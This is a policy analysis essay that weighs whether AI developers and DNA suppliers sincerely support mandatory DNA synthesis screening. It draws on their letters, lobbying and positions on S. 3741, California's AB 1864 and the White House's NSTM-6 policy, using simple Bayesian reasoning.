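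The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, also campaigns on AI policy. It promotes an international AI agreement and sent its own recommendations for President Trump's AI Action Plan. When it released the previous edition, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that American AI companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The index relies on a panel of outside experts partly to address concerns about bias, and its evidence sheets are public, so a skeptic can check the entries.

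### Whose preference is it?

Some people would reject any attempt to judge a company's sincerity because a company has no single mind. The index gives examples of leaders whose public positions differed from their companies' conduct. Its reviewers saw a gap between the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Google's political conduct. Elon Musk personally supported SB 1047, while his company xAI was largely silent on policy.

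The tests can apply to a company even if it has no mind. They measure how it ranks outcomes, and some corporate acts, such as sending an official letter or paying a lobbying firm, require the organization to settle on one answer. Observers forecast how a legislature will vote without assuming that its members agree, and an analyst can forecast a company's next letter in the same way. The analyst does have to record the company's acts separately from those of its people. For example, Musk's support for SB 1047 is separate from xAI's silence.

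The political spending of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute reports that he founded Leading the Future with Andreessen Horowitz. This super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, has raised more than $125 million and campaigns against "burdensome regulation," including safety testing before release. Lehane says that OpenAI doesn't directly fund any super PACs, but Brockman has influence inside the company, so an analyst should give his spending some weight, though less than if OpenAI had paid.

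The objection does limit how long an estimate lasts. A new chief executive or the outcome of a dispute between departments can change what the company does next, and earlier estimates may then be of little use.

### Reading silence

An analyst who dislikes a company will be tempted to treat every missing statement as concealment. Existing guides differ on how to treat silence. PRI, a network of investors, lists a failure to report lobbying spending as a red flag, meaning a reason to ask further questions. InfluenceMap gives silence no direct effect. The index leaves the matter to its reviewers, who disagreed about companies with little public record on whistleblowing. Some found nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation.

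To use silence as evidence under Bayes' rule, the hostile analyst has to estimate how often a sincere company would also have kept quiet. DeepSeek's silence on California bills is very weak evidence about its sincerity, because a Chinese company deals mainly with Chinese regulators, and DeepSeek has helped draft a national security standard in China.

The rule also provides a check against prejudice. In the worked example, the analyst's estimate is 53 percent before finding out whether the company spent its money. Under the same guesses, there is a 39 percent chance that it did, which would raise the estimate to 82, and a 61 percent chance that it didn't, which would lower it to 35. The weighted average is 53 again. So an analyst who would mark a company down for silence must also mark it up for speaking. An analyst who would treat the spending as a publicity stunt and its absence as proof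 of bad faith has reached a verdict before seeing the evidence.

### Motive and merit

A company can be right even when its position is strategic. Synthetic DNA may be the best chokepoint even if the person pointing to it wants to avoid rules on AI models. That depends on biology, so it would be a mistake to accept or reject the claim based on the speaker's sincerity.

The estimate of sincerity is useful for a different question, whether the speaker will keep helping. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70 percent of sincere companies and 20 percent of strategic ones would lobby next year to fund the inspectors. A company with an 82 percent chance of being sincere then has a 61 percent chance of helping, and one with a 35 percent chance of being sincere has a 37 percent chance. Unlike a verdict on sincerity, this forecast can be checked by seeing whether the company lobbies for the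 funding next year.

A lawmaker who finds the case for mandatory screening sound should pass the mandate even if she doubts the company's sincerity. If the case is unsound, a sincere company would be a dependable ally, but the policy would still be bad.

A company's motive does bear on the merit of its position when the person judging it has to take the company's word for something. Biologists can check a claim about DNA suppliers, but a claim that private tests found a model useless to weapon-makers depends on the tests and on the honesty of whoever reports them. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

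*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes the strongest case that safety arguments can serve other ends. Its framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how file-sharing programs were built to get around copyright law. The paper distinguishes technology that helps a company avoid existing law from technology that helps it shape future law. End-to-end encryption is an example of avoidance, since a company that can't read its users' messages saves the cost of handing them to investigators. The paper's examples of shaping future law are open model releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques, which can steer lawmakers toward voluntary standards that the industry controls.

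Their examples include arguments companies made to governments. In its 2023 response to a request for comment, OpenAI urged officials to focus on developing the "nascent" practice of evaluating AI risks. In 2024, Amodei argued that SB 1047 should not be too prescriptive, partly because the science of evaluating AI risks was still young. Google told the EU that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies would make it difficult to show compliance with the AI Act's draft dataset requirements.

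This evidence shows that the arguments are useful to the companies, which is weak evidence about motive. A company that cares about privacy and one that cares only about subpoenas would both encrypt messages and advertise the privacy, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yew and Judge don't argue that the technologies fail to protect people, and they note that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on intentions. Tran and colleagues cite a similar warning that a rule matching one group's preferences doesn't prove the group captured the regulator.

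To learn about motive, an analyst needs a case where the company's stated reason and its convenience would lead it to different positions. If Amodei meant what he said about immature science, Anthropic should accept stricter duties as the science improves. Anthropic later backed annual audits in Illinois, which is some evidence that he meant it, though the two bills differed in other ways.

Yew and Judge add that an argument can push binding rules off the agenda even if the person making it is honest and correct. A sincere company's campaign for DNA screening could still make lawmakers less willing to regulate AI models, so a lawmaker who wants both policies has to watch for that effect whatever she concludes about the company.

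### Safeguards for the analyst

Most of the errors above come from choices that the analyst makes after seeing the evidence. Four habits make these errors easier to catch:

- Fix the criteria in advance. The analyst should add the guessed percentages to the claim and the list of instruments that the record test already requires, and give the dated file to someone else before opening the company's record. Later changes are allowed, but readers should be able to see them.
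- Use two coders, as in the record test. Where possible, they should work from copies without the company's name. They should report kappa and publish the documents they disagreed on, since a dispute like the one over SB 53 tells readers more than a forced compromise.
- Run the same test on companies the analyst agrees with. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI guardrails, more than six times its federal lobbying spending for 2025. Anyone who discounts Brockman's political money as self-interest has to ask what Anthropic stands to gain from rules on its competitors.
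- Ask for the firm's reply. The company should get the coded table, not just the verdict, and enough time to answer. A document that the coders missed should change the code. A general statement of commitment shouldn't, but the analyst should publish it next to the table anyway.

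## The tests applied to DNA synthesis screening

The claim to be tested for 2026 is that the law should require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. The four relevant measures are two bills in Congress, a California law, and a White House policy for laboratories that take federal research money.

### The measures on offer

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first bill on January 29. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3741, would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding screening rules. According to a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, also titled *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, suppliers would have to screen orders, verify customers' identities and undergo audits. They would also help detect split orders, in which a buyer divides a dangerous sequence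 among several purchases to avoid suspicion. Penalties could reach $500,000 for a person and $750,000 for a company.

The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by November 12, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The assessment recommends that the sponsors merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in 2027 unless one passes in the last weeks of 2026.

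California acted first, when Governor Newsom signed Assemblymember Marc Berman's AB 1864 on September 30, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), covers companies that make synthetic DNA or RNA, or benchtop synthesis machines, in California or sell them to customers there. They must follow the federal government's September 2024 screening framework and post a public statement that they do. Federal officials wrote the framework as guidance, but the law makes every "should" in it a requirement. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 for each day of a violation, or about $1.8 million for a full year.

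The framework scheduled its stricter provisions for October 2026. One requires suppliers to check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), down from 200. California postponed those provisions until October 13, 2027.

On November 5 the White House issued NSTM-6, a national screening policy, 15 months after the deadline set by President Trump's executive order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST, the federal standards agency, has verified. It must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately, and one researcher's violation can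 count against the whole institution.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Status on November 12, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | DNA suppliers | $500,000 for a person, $750,000 for a company | Not passed |
| H.R. 10197 | Not checked | Not checked | Not passed |
| AB 1864 | Suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in California | $5,000 a day | Signed; stricter provisions start in October 2027 |
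| NSTM-6 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Issued; full force in October 2027 |

Even with the White House policy and the California law in force, a privately funded laboratory in Ohio can order from a Texas supplier that doesn't screen its orders, because the policy doesn't cover the buyer and the law doesn't cover the sale. Only Congress can close that gap for the whole country, so a company's position on the federal bills matters more than its praise for the White House policy.

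### What the June letter asked for

Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), organized an open letter on screening and published it late on June 3, according to *Open Letter* (2026) in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN. The full text and signatures are in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signers ask Congress to act "this session" to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the machines that make them. They also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening.

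They cite AI as the reason for urgency, writing that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. They call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed," but see a real possibility that the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors "will meaningfully erode." They also write that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI.

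An AI executive who signs this text concedes that products like his own may be making weapons easier to build. A developer that wanted only to argue for screening as a substitute for regulating AI would have preferred a text closer to Dean Ball's 2024 essay, which treated AI as the wrong place to intervene. But the concession gave away little, since Altman had made a similar one to the Senate in 2023.

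The only policy conclusion the signers drew from the risk concerns DNA. They don't ask for rules on AI models or argue against them. That let people who disagree about model rules sign the same letter, including Ball, now a senior fellow at FAI, and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of AI companies. The omission also means that the letter by itself is neither a substitute claim nor a complement claim.

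The passage on the states is more revealing. The signers want a consistent national standard and not "a patchwork of conflicting laws," but they also recommend that states consider requirements "based on existing federal and industry guidelines." AB 1864, then before the California Senate, proposed almost exactly that. In their 2025 submissions to the White House on AI models, however, Google and OpenAI had wanted states kept out of regulating them.

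The two situations differ too much for the statements to count as a contradiction. States could copy an existing federal text on DNA synthesis, but they had no federal text on model safety to copy, and more than a year separates the statements. Lawmakers could still fairly ask the executives who signed the letter whether they would accept state rules on AI models if every state copied one text, such as California's SB 53.

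### Who signed

A commission that advises Congress on biotechnology counted 69 signers in its June newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Jason Kwon, who wrote OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 in 2024, also signed.

Altman and Amodei run their companies, but the other three signatories run parts of Google, Microsoft and Meta, whose chief executives, Sundar Pichai, Satya Nadella and Mark Zuckerberg, did not sign. The letter does not show whether Hassabis directs Google's lobbying on DNA screening. An analyst should therefore record his signature as an act of the head of Google DeepMind, which is some evidence about Google but weaker than a letter from Google itself.

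Few AI investors signed. Two who did were Paul Graham, who founded the start-up funder Y Combinator, and Geoff Ralston, its former president, who now runs the Safe AI Fund. Nobody signed for Andreessen Horowitz or Air Street Capital, two investors skeptical of rules on AI models. Google and Microsoft are also large investors in AI developers, so a count of investors depends on whether the analyst includes them.

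A missing signature is hard to interpret because outsiders don't know whom the organizers asked. The signatures are also limited evidence because two think tanks proposed the letter and the executives agreed to it. In Korpi's terms, this makes the companies look more like consenters than protagonists.

### California's support lists

The support lists in the staff analyses of AB 1864 are a better record than the letter. Two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill. They had also sponsored SB 53, California's law on AI models.

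In April, the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Gene Synthesis Equipment Manufacturers and Providers* (2026) listed the sponsors of AB 1864 as supporters, along with a nurses' association, a teachers' union, two other organizations and 11 individuals, but no AI developers. The Assembly passed the bill 78–0 on May 26, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026).

Anthropic first appears two weeks later, in the California Senate Health Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), prepared for a June 10 hearing. It is still the only AI developer listed on June 23, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). By then, executives at the other four companies had signed a letter encouraging states to act, and a bill of the kind they described was moving through the legislature in California, where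 OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

I would not make much of their absence, since a bill that passes one chamber without a vote against it hardly needs help. The lack of opposition also reduces the credit Anthropic should get. Its letter put the company on record in its own words, but by June the bill had no registered opponents, so the letter can't have lost Anthropic any allies in Sacramento.

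OpenAI's endorsement on September 9 came after the legislature's last vote, on August 20, but it could still have influenced Governor Newsom, who didn't sign AB 1864 for another three weeks. Newsom had vetoed an earlier DNA screening bill, AB 70, in 2021, partly because he doubted that a patchwork of state and federal rules was the best approach. A second veto was possible but probably unlikely, since AB 1864 dropped the fees he had also objected to.

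### The four tests, company by company

OpenAI had gone further on the federal bill, S. 3741. When Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, his office named no AI developers among its endorsers, but by early June NSCEB was listing a LinkedIn post in which OpenAI said it was "proud to support" the bill. That moves OpenAI up a level on the ladder of support, from signing a joint letter to endorsing a numbered bill.

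The table applies each test to five developers and to Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that has opposed rules on models. "Not found" means the company is absent from the relevant letter or list. "Not checked" means the question is still open, because the company's 2026 lobbying filings, grants or statements may contain more. A "Not checked" entry counts neither for nor against the company.

| Company | Record | Jurisdictions | Acceptance | Reversal |
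|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | FAI: Altman signed. NSCEB: backed S. 3741. Filings not checked | NSCEB: backed the federal bill. Lehane's September post: backed California's, after it passed | NSCEB: endorsed a numbered bill. Money not checked | OpenAI's March 2024 comment: favored better screening. Period after the SB 1047 veto not checked |
| Anthropic | FAI: Amodei signed. California Senate Judiciary Committee: supported AB 1864. Filings not checked | FAI: Amodei asked Congress to act. California Senate Health Committee: company backed the state bill | California Senate Health Committee: wants safeguards in models too. Money not checked | Not checked |
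| Google | FAI: Hassabis signed. Filings not checked | California Senate Judiciary Committee: position on AB 1864 not found | Office of Senator Tom Cotton: not found among first backers of S. 3741. Money not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | FAI: Suleyman signed. Filings not checked | California Senate Judiciary Committee: position on AB 1864 not found | Office of Senator Tom Cotton: not found among first backers of S. 3741. Money not checked | Not checked |
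| Meta | FAI: Wang signed. Filings not checked | California Senate Judiciary Committee: position on AB 1864 not found | Office of Senator Tom Cotton: not found among first backers of S. 3741. Money not checked | Not checked |
| Andreessen Horowitz | FAI: signature not found. Filings not checked | California Senate Judiciary Committee: position on AB 1864 not found | Office of Senator Tom Cotton: not found among first backers of S. 3741. Money not checked | Not checked |

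The lobbying filings would be the quickest column to fill. Companies have filed LD-2s for three full quarters of 2026, which cover nearly all the time since Cotton and Klobuchar introduced their bill, S. 3741. If a company has publicly endorsed the bill, as OpenAI has, an LD-2 entry naming it would show that the company at least sent lobbyists to discuss it.

Nobody can run the reversal test on the June letter yet, because the threat of model rules was rising when the executives signed and hasn't gone away. The period after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 is more useful, because developers faced little pressure and federal screening policy then stalled. Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and they missed the deadline. As late as May 2026, the California Assembly's *AB 1864* (2026) described it as unclear whether the 2024 framework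 was still in place, and noted that Pennsylvania State University's website called it paused.

A developer that wanted screening for its own sake had an obvious reason to complain during that gap, and complaining would have done little to prevent rules on its models. The analyst should look for letters to the White House or public statements about the missed deadline, starting with the months before SB 53 began to advance in 2025.

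### Alongside model rules, or instead of them

Anthropic most clearly presented screening as a complement to safeguards in AI models. In its letter to the Senate Health Committee, it argued that advances in AI are lowering the barrier to designing dangerous biology, and that safeguards "must be built into models and paired with protections such as screening." Those safeguards could be voluntary, but Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 and asked Congress for a strong federal law, so it wasn't offering DNA screening in exchange for freedom from rules on AI models.

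OpenAI's claim has also become a complement claim. In 2024 it paired screening with voluntary testing by developers. In September 2026 it endorsed both AB 1864 and SB 813 in one post and asked Congress to make safety requirements mandatory. SB 813 sets up independent audits of AI systems, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Because those audits are optional, OpenAI committed to less in the post than Anthropic did by supporting annual audits in Illinois, though OpenAI's June blueprint had also proposed annual audits.

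This evidence isn't enough to classify Google, Microsoft and Meta. Their current positions on American model rules have not been checked, and their older positions are mixed. For example, Google opposed SB 1047, while Microsoft partly accepted European duties. One of these positions and an executive's signature on the screening letter would together amount to a substitute claim only if the company itself argued that screening makes model rules unnecessary.

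Andreessen Horowitz, which co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future, has the clearest record of opposing rules on AI models. But that record includes no recommendation on DNA screening, so there is no claim that regulation should start with materials to test.

The biology gives some support to the complement position. The California Assembly Health Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which identified four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA companies that were unlikely to screen orders. A safeguard in the chatbot would withhold those company names, and a screening mandate covering every supplier would make them useless. Until Congress covers all suppliers, a developer has a particular reason to add such a safeguard, since its chatbot can direct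 a plotter to the ones that don't screen.

California, at least, enacted both kinds of rule. Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion law on AI auditors on September 9 and the DNA bill on September 30.

### Why a signature reveals so little

The main weakness of the evidence is that DNA screening costs AI developers almost nothing. Some AI companies buy DNA for their own research, but AB 1864 expressly imposes no requirements on such customers.

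Under the acceptance test, a company should spend up to B + Δp × (U(S) − U(N)). B is its gain from goodwill and a lower chance of model rules, and the second term is the value to it of making the mandate likelier. For an AI developer, U(S) − U(N) is close to zero. Suppose one developer mildly wants the mandate and would gain $1 million from it, while another mildly dislikes it and would lose $1 million. If a signature raises the bill's chance of passing by one in a thousand, the second term is $1,000 for the first developer and minus $1,000 for the other. Both will sign if they expect even modest goodwill in return.

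Asking them to spend more doesn't help much. Suppose a lobbying campaign raises the chance by five percentage points, so that the last term becomes plus or minus $50,000. The two developers will now behave differently only if the campaign's price is within $50,000 of B. No outsider can estimate the value of goodwill and a lower chance of model rules that precisely. In the earlier example, where the companies had $40 million and $10 million at stake, the informative range was $2.5 million wide. Here it is $100,000. (All these figures are invented.)

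Even expensive support for screening is a poor guide to what an AI developer wants. Its position on model rules is a better guide because its money is at stake there. A developer that backs screening and also accepts binding duties on its own models has given up the main thing a strategic supporter would hope to gain. It may still care very little about DNA screening, but it has less reason to pretend that it does.

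Anthropic's few sentences to a California committee are better evidence of its sincerity than its chief executive's signature on the letter to Congress, because a company hoping to avoid rules on AI models would have had reason to sign the letter to Congress but not to send the one to the committee.

### The companies that would pay

DNA suppliers are in the opposite position, since a mandate would regulate them directly. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed S. 3741 when Cotton introduced it, four months before the AI executives signed anything. So did Aclid, which sells screening software and would gain customers from a mandate. Four Twist executives later signed the open letter, including James Diggans, who chairs the board of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the suppliers' voluntary screening body.

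These companies would bear costs under a mandate but would also gain on their competitors. The consortium's members, who have agreed to screen, represent about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity, according to the Senate Health Committee. Yet a 2025 survey the committee cites found that only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and machine makers confirmed that they screen. Screening is therefore common among the large firms, but hundreds of small ones have not confirmed that they do it. A mandate would add little to the large firms' costs and much more to those of rivals that skip the checks, a textbook case of raising rivals' costs.

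The suppliers' motive doesn't make them insincere. They would prefer a mandate to no new rule whether or not anyone was proposing to regulate AI, and sincerity requires only that. But their motive does help predict which mandates they will support. A supplier that already screens and only wants to burden its rivals should favor a law that accepts each company's own statement of compliance, and be less supportive of independent testing, which it might fail.

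Some DNA suppliers would probably fail an audit of their screening. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium tested suppliers by ordering dangerous sequences on behalf of customers of varying legitimacy. Neither consortium membership nor a company's own statement of compliance was enough to keep these sequences from going to fraudulent companies or home addresses. California's AB 1864 relies on such statements, backed by the threat of a lawsuit, whereas S. 3741 would require audits. The suppliers' endorsement of S. 3741 is therefore better evidence of sincerity than support for AB 1864 would have been.

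No DNA supplier appears on California's lists in April or June, though Twist has its headquarters in the state. The suppliers may have preferred a single national rule. But the letter that Twist's executives signed in June also encouraged state laws, so it's fair to ask them, as with the AI companies, why they didn't write to the committee.

### Biocom's objections

Biocom California, a trade association for biotechnology, drug, device and diagnostics companies, was the only organization to register against AB 1864. In April it was "opposed unless amended" and gave specific reasons. It objected to giving the state health department broad authority over DNA synthesis, a field in which it thought the department lacked expertise. It also objected to the 50-nucleotide threshold, to checks for split orders, to screening for sequences beyond the federal lists, and to built-in screening and tamper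 detection in benchtop machines. It said these provisions would burden small companies and slow research for uncertain benefits.

The May 18 version of the bill removed the health department's power to write rules, tied the law to the September 2024 framework alone, and stated that it didn't regulate customers, including companies doing drug research and manufacturing. After that, the Assembly recorded no opposition. The bill still included the 50-nucleotide threshold and the checks for split orders, so the health department's power and the possible regulation of customers had probably mattered more to Biocom than the technical rules. But Biocom may also have stopped opposing the bill because it saw the bill would pass.

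The evidence on the threshold supports Biocom less than its letter suggests. The Senate Health Committee cites a 2025 comparison of six screening programs, all of which could check sequences of 50 nucleotides. But following up their alerts still takes staff time, and shorter sequences are more likely to match harmless organisms by chance.

In the compromise, lawmakers removed the only means of updating the law without passing another one. Five weeks after Newsom signed the law, the White House replaced the framework it relies on, so suppliers in California must now follow a 2024 document that the federal government has abandoned. A supplier certified under the new federal policy will probably satisfy most of the old framework, but a supplier with only private customers can meet California's standard without using NIST-verified software.

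Biocom's record is easier to judge than the AI companies' because Biocom said what it stood to lose. It specified nucleotide lengths and named the agency it didn't trust, so its conduct could be compared with its demands when the text changed. Biocom also said that oversight belongs at the federal level. A good test of whether it means that is what it tells Congress about S. 3741, which would require audits as well as screening. It was not among the bill's first endorsers.

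### What the record supports so far

The evidence of sincerity is stronger for the DNA suppliers that endorsed S. 3741 than for any AI company. The suppliers asked early for a numbered bill that would bind them, and they had a lasting commercial reason to want it.

Anthropic has the best record among the AI companies. It backed AB 1864 in its own name while the bill was pending. It also accepts rules on AI models, so a wish to avoid such rules doesn't explain its support for screening. How much it cares about screening remains uncertain. Its $20 million gift to Public First Action was for AI guardrails, so it doesn't count as spending on DNA screening.

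OpenAI's record is consistent with sincere support, but it doesn't yet rule out the alternative. OpenAI named the federal bill and has favored better screening since 2024. But it asked for less regulation overall when the threat of regulation fell after SB 1047, and for more when the threat returned. All its known support for numbered screening bills dates from after that return. If OpenAI's enthusiasm for rules on AI models fades again, its conduct on screening then will be much more informative than anything it did in 2026.

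Google, Microsoft and Meta should be listed as "untested." An executive from each signed a letter that any company could have signed, and none of the three is on record endorsing a specific bill. Andreessen Horowitz has no known position on screening, so the tests don't apply to it.

Several events in 2027 could change these judgments. If sponsors reintroduce the federal bills in January, the five companies whose executives told Congress to act "this session" can repeat the request and cite the bills by number. A lawmaker could set a harder test by putting screening and duties on AI models in one bill. OpenAI and Anthropic have said enough that they should be expected to support that combination, and a refusal from either would count against that company. For the other three, support or opposition would be the first clear evidence of what they want.

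Developers will have a second opportunity to show sincerity when the detailed rules are written. The White House policy requires NIST to set the screening standards, but NIST's duties depend on available funding. A developer that wants screening to work could lobby for that money and argue for testing against AI-designed sequences, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants in the federal law. The developer's own models may produce such sequences, so it would have useful expertise.

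California offers a smaller and cheaper test. The state's Department of Justice expects enforcing the law to cost $2.3 million a year from mid-2027, including three attorneys and outside experts. The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *AB 1864* (2026) lists that request alongside forecasts of state deficits of around $35 billion a year. The legislature would also have to amend the law before it could adopt the new federal standard. Neither the funding nor the amendment will attract much publicity, and neither is likely to affect whether California regulates AI models. A company that argues for them will have little to gain except better screening.
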